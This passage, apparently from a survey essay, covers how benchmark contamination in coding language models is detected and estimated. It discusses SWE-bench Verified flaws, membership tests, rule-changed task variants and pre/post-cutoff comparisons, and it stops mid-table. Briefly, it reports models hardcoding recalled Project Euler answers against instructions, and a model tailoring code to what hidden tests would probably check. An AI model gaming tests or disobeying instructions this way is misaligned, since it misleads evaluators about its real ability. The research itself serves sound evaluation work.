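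Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with human judges in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They split each issue into pieces, ordered from general to specific, and showed the model the identifier and a few pieces, then added more in each round. The judges looked for correct details that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt and sorted them into three levels of recall: the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, and the actual code or tests. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and recalled code or tests on more than 18%.

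The 18% is more meaningful than the 65%, because a capable engineer can often guess the affected function, and sometimes the repair, from half an issue. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* doesn't report the same test on issues newer than the models, which would have shown how many of the 65% were good guesses.

A model that fails this kind of test may have learned the fix but not its label. Someone who fixed a bug years ago probably wouldn't recognise it by its number, but would remember it on seeing the code. The GPT-5 questioner needed up to 15 turns for each task, which suggests that a single direct question would have missed much of what the model remembered. A commercial model may also have been trained to decline requests for verbatim text.

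### Tests that demand what the task never states

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django 14725, the tests require a new setting named exactly `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this setting had appeared around Django 4.1, which it had evidently learned from the release notes or something like them. It added the setting because the hidden tests would probably check for it. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

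OpenAI also found a fault in SWE-bench Verified that has nothing to do with memorisation. It audited 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests for a Pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
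| The tests check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | A SymPy task describes one bug, but the original change fixed three and the tests cover them all |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, a score achieved without such knowledge could not exceed 83.6%.

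These flaws make memory much more valuable. Suppose a model writes a working fix with probability *s*, and a working fix also meets the test's unstated demand with probability *q*. The model then passes with probability *s* × *q*. If it remembers the unstated detail, *q* becomes 1 and the pass rate rises to *s*. With *s* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.05, the pass rate rises from 4.5% to 90%. On a fair task, *q* is already 1, so remembering a function's name gains nothing, and remembering the whole fix adds at most 10 points. A strong model therefore gains most from memory on the flawed tasks, where ability affects the pass rate least.

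The same thing can happen with a snake game. An automatic check might look for the snake's body in a variable called `snake`, or restart the game by calling `resetGame()`, even though the standing prompt mentions neither name. A model that reproduces a popular tutorial would pass, while one that designed an equally good game from scratch could fail. The check itself would then create the link the tester sees between recall and success.

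OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning on SWE-bench Pro revealed fewer and milder cases of recall, and none included a complete fix.

### Remembered answers to Project Euler

Recall is easier to recognise when the answer is a number. Project Euler is a website with about a thousand mathematical programming problems, each with a single numerical answer. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) had three inexpensive models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) write Java programs for 992 of these problems. They instructed the models to compute each answer and not to insert a known one.

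The models often did not follow this instruction and returned a fixed number instead. Adikari and Herath compared 1,843 of these numbers with the published answers and found 92 matches. For problems 1 to 100, 44.3% of the fixed numbers were correct, compared with only 0.1% from problem 401 onwards. All but one of the matches came from problems 1 to 345. People have discussed the early problems online for about twenty years and the later ones much less, so the models seem to have recalled the answers they could and made up the rest.

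Many Project Euler answers have so many digits that a lucky guess is very unlikely, so a matching answer is stronger evidence than a few matching lines of code. But the early problems are also the easiest. A model that reasons before it writes could work out some of the answers and enter them as fixed numbers, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. The 44.3% also combines very different results. In one set-up with GPT-5.4 mini, 15 of 16 fixed numbers were correct, while in three of the four set-ups with Claude Haiku 4.5, none were. Adikari and Herath ran each set-up only once.

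### Min-K% probability

Statistical tests of membership try to tell whether a text was in the training data without having the model recite it. The best known is Min-K% probability, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that surprise the model, while a text from its training data contains fewer. The tester feeds the text to the model, records the probability it gives to each token, and averages the logarithms of the lowest *k* per cent:

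$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } k\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $E$ is the number of tokens in that lowest group. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20. The score for a ten-token line from a snake game would then depend on its two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is −3.45, and if they are 0.5 and 0.6, it is −0.60. A score nearer zero suggests that the line was in the training data.

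The test requires the probability the model assigns to every token in a text that the tester supplies. Most commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so Liang and colleagues ruled out such measures.

Researchers usually judge a membership test by its AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, whose training texts were old Wikipedia articles and whose other texts described events from 2023 onwards.

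The comparison was flawed because old and new articles differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) replaced the training articles with old ones that the model had never seen, and Min-K% still separated them from the new ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that used only which words an article contained, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones.

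*CheckMIABench* uses a cleaner comparison. It takes saved copies of the Pythia models from partway through training and tests whether Min-K% can distinguish texts already used in training from those used later. Because developers shuffle the training data, both sets contain the same kinds of text. For models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Min-K% had an AUC between 0.489 and 0.502, which is no better than chance. The five other tests did no better.

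Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, had already found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason they give is that models read an enormous amount of text only once or a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. The other is that new texts overlap with old ones, which blurs the boundary between texts inside and outside the training data. Snake is an extreme case, because a version written yesterday shares most of its code with thousands of older ones and would look familiar to any model. *CheckMIABench* notes, citing earlier work, that the tests may work better on code from GitHub than on other text.

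### The peakedness of repeated outputs

Another test needs no probabilities, only many answers to the same prompt. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, reasoned that a model that has memorised an answer will keep giving nearly the same one, even when the software samples at random. The tester first obtains a greedy answer $s_0$ and then *n* sampled answers, typically 50 at a temperature of 0.8. The peakedness is the share of sampled answers that are close to the greedy one:

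$$\text{Peak} = \frac{\text{number of samples } s_i \text{ with } \text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha \, l}{n}$$

ED is the edit distance in tokens, $l$ is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. So a sample counts as close if at most five edits turn it into the greedy answer. Dong and colleagues flag a task as contaminated if the peakedness exceeds 0.01, so one close sample out of 50 is enough.

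They tried this on models that they had deliberately trained on HumanEval, and it classified 71.5% of cases correctly, compared with 56.3% for Min-K%. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, got the opposite result with much smaller models, of up to 410 million parameters. Each test had to separate tasks a model had trained on from tasks it hadn't, so guessing would score 50%. For the largest model, peakedness scored above 55% in only 7 of 27 conditions, and Min-K% did so in 25. When all of that model's parameters were trained on HumanEval tasks, the results were:

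| Copies of each task in the training data | Peakedness | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |

Peakedness worked only after a model had memorised answers almost word for word. Training on leaked tasks could make them more predictable to a model while its answers still varied. Sela's results also explain why Min-K% can perform very well in some studies and fail in others. It detects a small set of texts on which a model has just been trained repeatedly, but not a text that appeared once among billions in its training data.

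High peakedness isn't proof of memorisation either. Dong and colleagues argue that if each token has a probability of 0.95, two samples will share the same 100 tokens less than 1% of the time. But at 0.99 per token, the figure is about 37%, and a model can assign probabilities that high simply because a task has one obvious solution. The 100-token cap is a particular problem for the standing prompt, since the opening of a web page is mostly boilerplate and styling. Fifty snake games could be almost identical in their first 100 tokens and differ completely in how the snake moves.

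### How further training hides the traces

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, makes these statistical tests even less reliable. Current models go through this stage after learning from worked examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied how it affects ten detection methods on six mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to unrelated questions, and another on such solutions plus worked solutions to half of the benchmark questions. The first copy averaged 38.4% on the benchmarks and the second 47.2%. Several methods could then tell the leaked questions from the others reasonably well, with AUCs of about 0.73 for Min-K% and 0.89 for a method that also uses a reference model.

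Next, they briefly trained the copy that had seen the leaked questions with reinforcement learning on unrelated ones. Most of the methods got steadily worse as this training went on. The advantage from the leak shrank, but this copy still scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for one that had gone through the same stages without the leaked questions. In a second experiment, they took models that could already reason well and, as the final step, trained them on worked solutions to benchmark questions. The models' scores rose sharply, but nearly all the methods performed close to chance, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen.

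A developer could therefore train on a benchmark, by accident or on purpose, and leave almost no evidence that these tests could detect. The experiments didn't include programming tasks, but the developers of coding models use the same kinds of training.

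## Changing the task to separate recall from ability

A tester can also give the model a task variant, which is a familiar task changed so that a remembered solution no longer passes, and see whether the model still succeeds. If a model gets the standard snake game right 19 times out of 20 but a variant only 5 times out of 20, recall may have produced much of the first score. But the variant may also be harder, and most of the published experiments cannot easily rule that out.

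### A ladder of snake variants

Several variants at increasing distance from the original tell a tester more than one, because the step at which the score falls suggests what the model was relying on. The movement code of a typical published snake game looks something like this:

```
const head = { x: snake[0].x + dx, y: snake[0].y + dy };
if (outside(head) || onBody(head)) return endGame();
snake.unshift(head);
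if (head.x === food.x && head.y === food.y) placeFood();
else snake.pop();
```

In the ladder below, the three single rule changes are alternatives at the same step:

| Step | Change | What fails in the remembered program | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | The prompt describes the rules without the word "snake" | Nothing | The original tests |
| Renamed elements | A train picks up passengers and gains a carriage for each | Only the text on the screen | The original tests, and a search of the page for the word "snake" |
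| One changed rule: shrinking | The snake starts with ten cells, loses one whenever it eats, and wins when one is left | `else snake.pop()`, which removes nothing after a meal | Put food in front of a ten-cell snake and advance one step. The length should be 9, and the old program gives 11 |
| One changed rule: hexagonal grid | Six keys steer the snake in six directions | The first line, because `dx` and `dy` only ever hold four directions | Steer a three-cell snake in each direction in clockwise order, one step each. The head should end where it started |
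| One changed rule: moving wall | A one-cell block of wall moves one cell to the right after each step | `outside(head)`, which checks only the edges of the board | Let the block move onto the head. The game should end |
| Interacting rules | The snake shrinks and the wall moves. If the block hits the body, it destroys that cell and turns the cells behind it into food | `head.x === food.x`, which allows for only one piece of food | Let the block hit the fourth cell of a ten-cell snake. Three cells and six new pieces of food should remain, and eating one piece should leave two cells |
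| Unusual language | A text version of the original game in Brainfuck, which reads one letter per step and prints the board | Every line | The interpreter accepts the program, and the board is right after each step |

The first two steps test whether the model can find a solution without the usual wording. They are not strictly task variants, since a remembered program still passes.

The tests have to read the positions of the snake, the food and the wall. Every version of the prompt should ask for the same two functions, one that advances the game by a step and one that returns the positions, so that the tests don't depend on remembered variable names. The tester should also search GitHub for each variant, because somebody may already have published, for example, a hexagonal snake game.

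How a program fails is often more informative than the pass rate. If the snake in the shrinking variant grows when it eats, the model has followed the usual rule despite the prompt, which suggests a remembered program or template. A program that crashes, or removes three cells instead of two, suggests ordinary difficulty with the task.

A model can pass the shrinking variant by recalling the whole game and editing one line. Finding the right line and changing it correctly takes some ability, so a pass rules out pure copying but not heavy use of a template. With the interacting rules, the model can reuse much less of the template.

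Small score differences between steps mean little without many attempts. If a model's true pass rate is 85% on each of two versions and it attempts each version 20 times, its two scores will differ by at least 10 percentage points about half the time.

### Rewording the prompt

The most informative rewording experiment on recent models comes from a benchmark for code search. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, started with 342 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems that grows as new contests take place. OpenAI's o1 rewrote each problem with new names, a new setting and new variable names, while keeping the same algorithm. People then checked that the meaning had not changed, and the researchers confirmed that programs which had passed the original tests still passed the new ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one attempt at each version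 in each of five programming languages:

| Model | Date of the contest problems | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | September 2024 to January 2025 | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January to April 2025 | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2024 to January 2025 | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January to April 2025 | 28.5% | 30.3% |

Rewording lowered Gemini's score on both the older problems and the 2025 ones, but lowered Claude's only on the older ones. Difficulty alone is hard to square with this result, because if the new wording had made the 2025 problems harder, Claude should have lost points on them too.

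Xue and colleagues conclude that Gemini had memorised problems from both sets and Claude only the older ones. The training dates don't fit this conclusion well. Claude's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, but its training data run to July, later than any of the problems. Gemini's stated cutoff is January 2025, yet it lost 6.5 points on problems that mostly came later. Its losses on those problems also ranged from 1.1 points in C++ to 14.3 in Ruby, a wide spread if the only cause was that it no longer recognised the problems. Xue and colleagues add that checking the tests during the rewriting may have exposed some programs that had passed only because the original tests were weak. Recall probably explains part of the losses, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

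Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, changed far less of the wording. They took 750 problems that GPT-4o (2024) had already solved from the practice site LeetCode and replaced one to three keywords in each with synonyms. GPT-4o solved about 93% with one word replaced and 90.7% with three. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relied on memory.

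The 750 problems were chosen because GPT-4o had solved them, so the experiment can't support that conclusion. If GPT-4o had a 93% chance of solving each one on any attempt, it would score about 93% on a second attempt even with the wording unchanged. Jo and colleagues don't report such a repeat, so the entire first drop could be due to chance. The further fall from one replaced word to three is only about two points. A tester who rewords the snake prompt should therefore also rerun the original at the same time, with the same number of attempts.

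*Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) proposes DyCodeEval, a method that generates new versions of existing problems by putting a different story around the same logic. A tester can do the same for a single game by writing several new descriptions just before the test and keeping them private.

### Changing the rules

The best-known early experiment with changed rules is in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which compared models on ordinary tasks and on versions that changed one of the usual assumptions. For example, a programming task might use a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The paper calls the changed versions counterfactual, but they are unrelated to the counterfactual test for memorisation, which compares two models with different training data. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models*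 (2023), the experiment covered 11 tasks and included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, though usually still better than chance. The paper included separate questions to check whether each model had understood the new conditions. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly and still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of its losses. The changed tasks may still have been harder for it, just as a person who has always counted from 0 will make mistakes when counting from 1, without having memorised any answers. These models are now three years old, so the size of the gap has little bearing on current ones, but the comprehension check is worth copying.

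In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) used a language model to turn existing problems, such as those in HumanEval, into new ones. They tested 51 models on the resulting benchmark, EvoEval. Scores were on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval, and the drop ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%, which changed the ranking of the models considerably.

The average drop is weak evidence of recall, since the new problems were not matched to the old ones in difficulty. The differences in the drop between models are more informative, because every model was tested on the same new problems. But a harder test tends to lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, so a larger drop doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised more of HumanEval.

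*Vibe Coding Failures* (Sweigart, 2025), a less formal source on Invent with Python, describes eight apps that ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to write correctly. A one-sentence request for pinball produced Pong. Sweigart then told the models not to make Pong and asked for two flippers, realistic gravity and sides that funnel the ball towards the flippers. The results still had no working collisions and an empty playing field. The models also wrote rectangular mazes easily, but their circular mazes had unreachable areas and almost straight paths to the exit.

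Sweigart thinks models tend towards the common programs in their training data. The Pong result fits this well, because the models wrote a different and much more common game. The circular maze is less clear evidence. As with the hexagonal snake, only the geometry changes, but circular walls are also harder to draw and to check for collisions. Sweigart also observes that the models did badly on anything spatial, which could explain several of the failures without any tendency towards common programs. A list of failures also can't show how often such requests succeed.

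Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these prompts on current models. The drift towards Pong may have weakened, judging by the original games that Claude models built in 2026. Sweigart's page gives the full prompts, so repeating the test would take an afternoon, though newer models may have been trained on the page.

### Writing in an unusual language

Rewriting a program in an unusual programming language changes every line but not its algorithm. The usual choices are esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or experiments. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a tape of numbers and change them. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

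For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked five models to solve them in these four languages and a fifth, Unlambda. The prompt included documentation for the language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 6.2% in any of the esoteric languages in one attempt without examples. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Even when the models could see error messages and revise their programs up to five times, the highest score was 11.2%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels.

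On its own, this looks like strong evidence that skill in Python depends on familiarity with it, since GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged with Python, against 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. But three months later, two of the same models did very differently on the same problems when Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran them as coding agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

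| Language | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, one attempt | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% as an agent, so its near-zero score in one attempt can't mean that it was unable to apply its knowledge of algorithms in a new language. Both models scored close to zero in one attempt, so that test couldn't distinguish between them, even though one could solve nearly every problem with tools and the other very few.

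The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced a working program of 24,500 bytes. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64.

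The ban shows how much these agents relied on a familiar language, though not specifically on Python. GPT-5.4 still solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. The ban also shows that much of the difficulty comes from writing long Brainfuck programs by hand, because the writer has to track every position on the tape and one mistake can ruin the result. Human programmers have the same trouble, and it has little to do with how many Brainfuck programs they have read.

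Another experiment separated knowing a strategy from being able to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, solved 12 Brainfuck problems. Giving it a written description of the generator strategy made no difference, but giving it a small library of helper code, which contained no solutions, raised its score to 64. Sonnet could evidently solve most of the problems once it had working building blocks, so its original score is weak evidence of whether it had memorised the algorithms.

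Rarity doesn't predict the scores well either. Whitespace has more GitHub projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), yet every model scored zero on Whitespace in the first study. In the second study, Whitespace was the easiest language for the weaker agents, perhaps because an agent that can run its program has a chance to notice and fix errors. In the first study, for example, GPT-5.4 surrounded its Whitespace program with visible text, which the interpreter rejects.

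Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't explain the gap, because models have solved olympiad mathematics and open research problems. But those problems are difficult in a different way, and a model can be excellent at proofs and still lose its place in a long string of Brainfuck symbols. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper test would need an invented mini-language of matched complexity, with some models trained on more of it than others.

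Models have less trouble with languages closer to familiar ones. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested four esoteric languages, all derived from Python according to Sharma and Chopra. Given documentation and a few examples, models wrote some correct programs, and accuracy in one of the languages, Pyth, rose from 16.7% to 30.8%.

Any published language may have been in the training data, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that theirs were entirely new to the models. A private language removes this doubt. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses a language with 22 characters that its inventor has kept off the internet. The model gets a list of valid tokens and one example program with its output, then has 50 attempts to work out the language and solve a simple problem, such as printing the Fibonacci numbers. A solution on the first attempt earns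 100 points, and each further attempt lowers the score by two points. The score measures how quickly a model learns from feedback, so it isn't comparable with a one-shot coding score.

### When the variant is simply harder

A comparison of two database programs shows how badly difficulty can confuse the result. Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026), in *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, had four models write tests for LevelDB, an open-source program, and for part of SAP HANA, a commercial database with secret code. They measured the mutation score, the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests detect. Given only the source code, all four models scored 100% on LevelDB, while the best score on SAP HANA was 10.25%. Adding files that described the surrounding code raised the best SAP HANA score to 25.14%.

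Bekmyradov and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation, and they print one generated test that closely resembles the original. But the part of SAP HANA they used has 70,678 lines of code, against 21,207 for LevelDB, and they acknowledge that it is more complex. The LevelDB scores are also too high to come from recall alone, because the human-written tests detected only 52.79% of the faults and a model that reproduced them exactly would have scored about the same. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gap is due to familiarity.

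The same objection applies to the snake ladder. A hexagonal board needs different drawing code and six keys, so even a model that had never seen a snake game would probably find it harder than a square one. The shrinking snake is a better variant because a correct program needs only one more `snake.pop()` and a check for the win. To compare difficulty, the tester can ask a few programmers to write both versions without looking at published games, and record how long they take and how often their first attempt passes. If both versions take people about the same time, a large gap in the model's scores is harder to attribute to difficulty.

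Even without volunteers, the tester should write a reference solution for each variant and check that it passes the tests. The tester should also run a few published snake games through the same tests. If any of them passes, the variant doesn't exclude recall. For EsoLang-Bench, one of the two researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and the interpreters. This proves that those problems can be solved, but not that they are as easy as in Python. The researcher could also run the code while writing it, which a model with one attempt can't do.

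An unclear prompt can also lower the score. If the moving-wall prompt says that the wall moves "after each turn", this could mean after each step of the game or after each change of direction, and a good program based on the wrong reading would fail the test. The tester can check for this as *Reasoning or Reciting?* did, by asking about the rules in a separate conversation. For example, the tester could ask how far the wall moves if the snake goes straight ahead for three steps. If the model's answers vary, the tester should rewrite the prompt before counting any failures.

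The strongest control is to make the same change to an unfamiliar task. The tester could invent a game in which a lighthouse beam gets longer each time a ship reaches harbour, and a variant in which the beam gets shorter. If reversing the rule lowers the score as much in the lighthouse game as in Snake, the change itself is probably hard. If only the Snake score falls, familiarity with the usual game is more likely the cause. A simple calculation can then remove the effect of difficulty from the estimate. The original versions of the two games should have similar pass rates, because a score close to zero cannot fall much.

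Even with this control, the extra drop in Snake can overstate how much recall added to the original score. A model trained on thousands of programs with growing snakes may still make the snake grow when the task changes that rule, whereas it has no familiar rule for lighthouse beams to repeat by mistake. The extra drop then includes this interference as well as the lost benefit of recall. Sorting the failures helps here too, because the tester can count separately the programs in which the snake still grows.

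## Estimating how much familiarity raises the score

A model that recites parts of a published solution, or fails when someone changes a familiar task, has probably benefited from memory, but the benefit may be small. If a model passes the snake test 95% of the time, a tester wants to know whether it would score 94% or 50% on an equally hard game that nobody had published.

Score inflation is the part of the score that would vanish in that case:

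$$\text{inflation} = s_{\text{familiar}} - s_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Here $s_{\text{familiar}}$ is the pass rate on the familiar tasks, and $s_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ is the pass rate the model would have on equally hard tasks that had no public solutions before its training cutoff. The tester can measure only $s_{\text{familiar}}$ directly, so they need a substitute for $s_{\text{unfamiliar}}$.

Suppose a language model writes a program from memory in a share $r$ of its attempts and passes with probability $a$ when it does. In the other attempts it works the program out and passes with probability $s$. Its score is $ra + (1-r)s$, so memory changes the score by $r(a-s)$. Memory can add at most $1-s$, and it lowers the score if remembered code fails the tests more often than newly written code.

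### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

The simplest estimate is the pass rate on tasks published before the training cutoff minus the pass rate on tasks published after it. LiveCodeBench has allowed this comparison since 2024 because each of its contest problems has a date, and later benchmarks have used the same method.

The LiveCodeBench problems in the rewording experiment by Xue and colleagues can be split by date. With the original wording, Gemini 3 Flash scored 5 points lower on the later problems than on the earlier ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 6 points lower. Only Gemini's drop lines up with its training cutoff, because Claude's training data run past the newest problems.

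Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSEffi-Bench*, applied the method to 1,000 data-science tasks adapted from Stack Overflow questions. They compared 904 tasks from questions asked before June 2024 with 96 from later questions. The 16 models passed an average of 45.8% of the older tasks and 42.3% of the newer ones, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's pass rate fell by 14.7 points, but five models did better on the newer tasks, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 4.2 points.

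The split uses the same date for all 16 models, although their training cutoffs differ. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, have probably seen many questions from after June 2024. For them, the split compares two groups of familiar tasks, so it would show little inflation however much they had memorised.

Program speed is another hint. The original questions were about making slow code faster, so a model that remembered the accepted answer should have had a speed advantage on the older tasks. Yet eight of the 16 models had better speed scores on the newer tasks when only correct programs were counted. Gong and colleagues call the comparison a sensitivity check and don't claim that it rules out memorisation.

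Small samples make the estimate imprecise. With 904 older tasks and 96 newer ones, a model that passes about half of each has a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way on the difference in pass rates. Averaging over 16 models helps only partly, because they all faced the same 96 tasks. If those tasks were unusually hard, every model's score on them would fall. To measure the difference to within 5 points, a tester would need about 770 tasks in each group.

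The newer tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. GPT-5.4 passed 76.8% of the DSEffi-Bench tasks on NumPy, a very common Python library, but 37.6% of those on less common libraries. If 10% of all the tasks used one of the less common libraries instead of NumPy, the model's score would fall by 3.9 points, slightly more than the average fall in the study. Programming contests can also get harder over the years, and people tend to ask easy questions first.

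A tester can check whether the later tasks are harder by running an older model whose cutoff comes before both groups of tasks. That model can't have memorised either group, so any fall in its score reflects difficulty. The tester can also plot several models' scores by the month the tasks were released. If each model's score drops just after its own cutoff, memory is the likely cause, but if all the scores drop in the same month, the tasks probably got harder.

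Snake is too old for such a split. The tester would have to compare it with newly invented games, and the estimate would depend on how closely their difficulty matched Snake's.

### Recalled and unrecalled tasks in the same benchmark

A tester can also compare a model's scores on the tasks it demonstrably recalls with its scores on the rest of the same benchmark. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative results of this kind for current models. Its benchmark asks coding agents to build 186 complete software projects in 11 programming languages. For each project, the agent gets a written specification and an empty folder, with no internet access. It passes the task only if its project passes every hidden test. The public projects on which the tasks are based have a median of about 7,400 lines of code.

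The agents never see the hidden tests, but they can run their own programs and fix errors for up to four hours, so these aren't one-shot coding scores. Over four runs, pass@1 ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.

To look for recall, Ding and colleagues measured the 12-token containment of each agent's code in the original project, using one run per model:

| Model | Pass@1 | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Pass rate on tasks above 50%, minus the rest |
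|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | not applicable |

Seven other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6, had no task with containment above 33.4%. They worked from the same specifications, so shared names and ordinary conventions evidently don't produce a containment of 50%, let alone 98%. The three leading Claude models must have reproduced a good deal of these projects from memory.

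Yet this recall seems to have had little effect on their overall scores. Claude Opus 5 recalled 25 projects, 13% of the benchmark. If memory caused the whole 9.6-point difference on those tasks, it added only about 1.3 points to the overall score. The same calculation gives 0.7 points for Opus 4.8 and almost nothing for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 61.2% without any sign of copying, so a model doesn't need to recall the code to do well on this benchmark.

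The differences are imprecise, because each compares a group of 24 to 30 tasks with the rest in a single run. For Opus 5, the 9.6-point difference is between two and three extra projects. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about 20 points either way for each model. Even at the top of these intervals, memory would add no more than about 4 points to the overall score, because the models recalled so few of the projects.

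Ding and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, so the true effect of memory could be larger or smaller than the measured one. The recalled projects may be the best-known ones, and if well-known projects are also bigger or more complicated, memory may have raised the models' chances on them from well below average to about average. But short, conventional projects are easier both to recall and to write, which could make the effect look larger than it is. Containment also misses functional memorisation, so memory may have helped with some of the "unrecalled" tasks.

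Good tests probably helped keep the effect small. Memory helps most when tests require something that the task description leaves out, as with the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In *E2E-SWE*, engineers wrote the specification to cover every tested behaviour, and AI reviewers looked for gaps. An AI judge later audited 744 attempts and blamed the task for outcome-changing failures in only 2.2% of them. The tests therefore contained few unstated requirements that a model could meet by remembering the original project. BOBA-Bench is also consistent with a small effect, since models did not pass measurably more often on the repositories they had memorised.

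Much larger effects have turned up on short tasks. In the MBPP comparison by Riddell and colleagues, StarCoderBase scored 37 points higher on the 104 tasks with a perfect match in its training data than on the other 396, while CodeGen-NL scored about 10 points lower on them. Using CodeGen-NL's result to adjust for difficulty puts StarCoderBase's advantage on the matched tasks at about 48 points, which accounts for about 10 points of its overall score of 42% on all 500 tasks. Both models are old and weak, and the calculation assumes that they found the same tasks difficult, but the advantage is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a lot.

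### A difference of differences

The calculation with CodeGen-NL used a second model to account for difficulty. When no suitable second model exists, the tester can use unfamiliar tasks instead. This requires four pass rates, measured on familiar and unfamiliar tasks before and after the same kind of change.

Suppose a model gets these results. The figures are invented:

| Tasks | Original version | Changed version | Drop |
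|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
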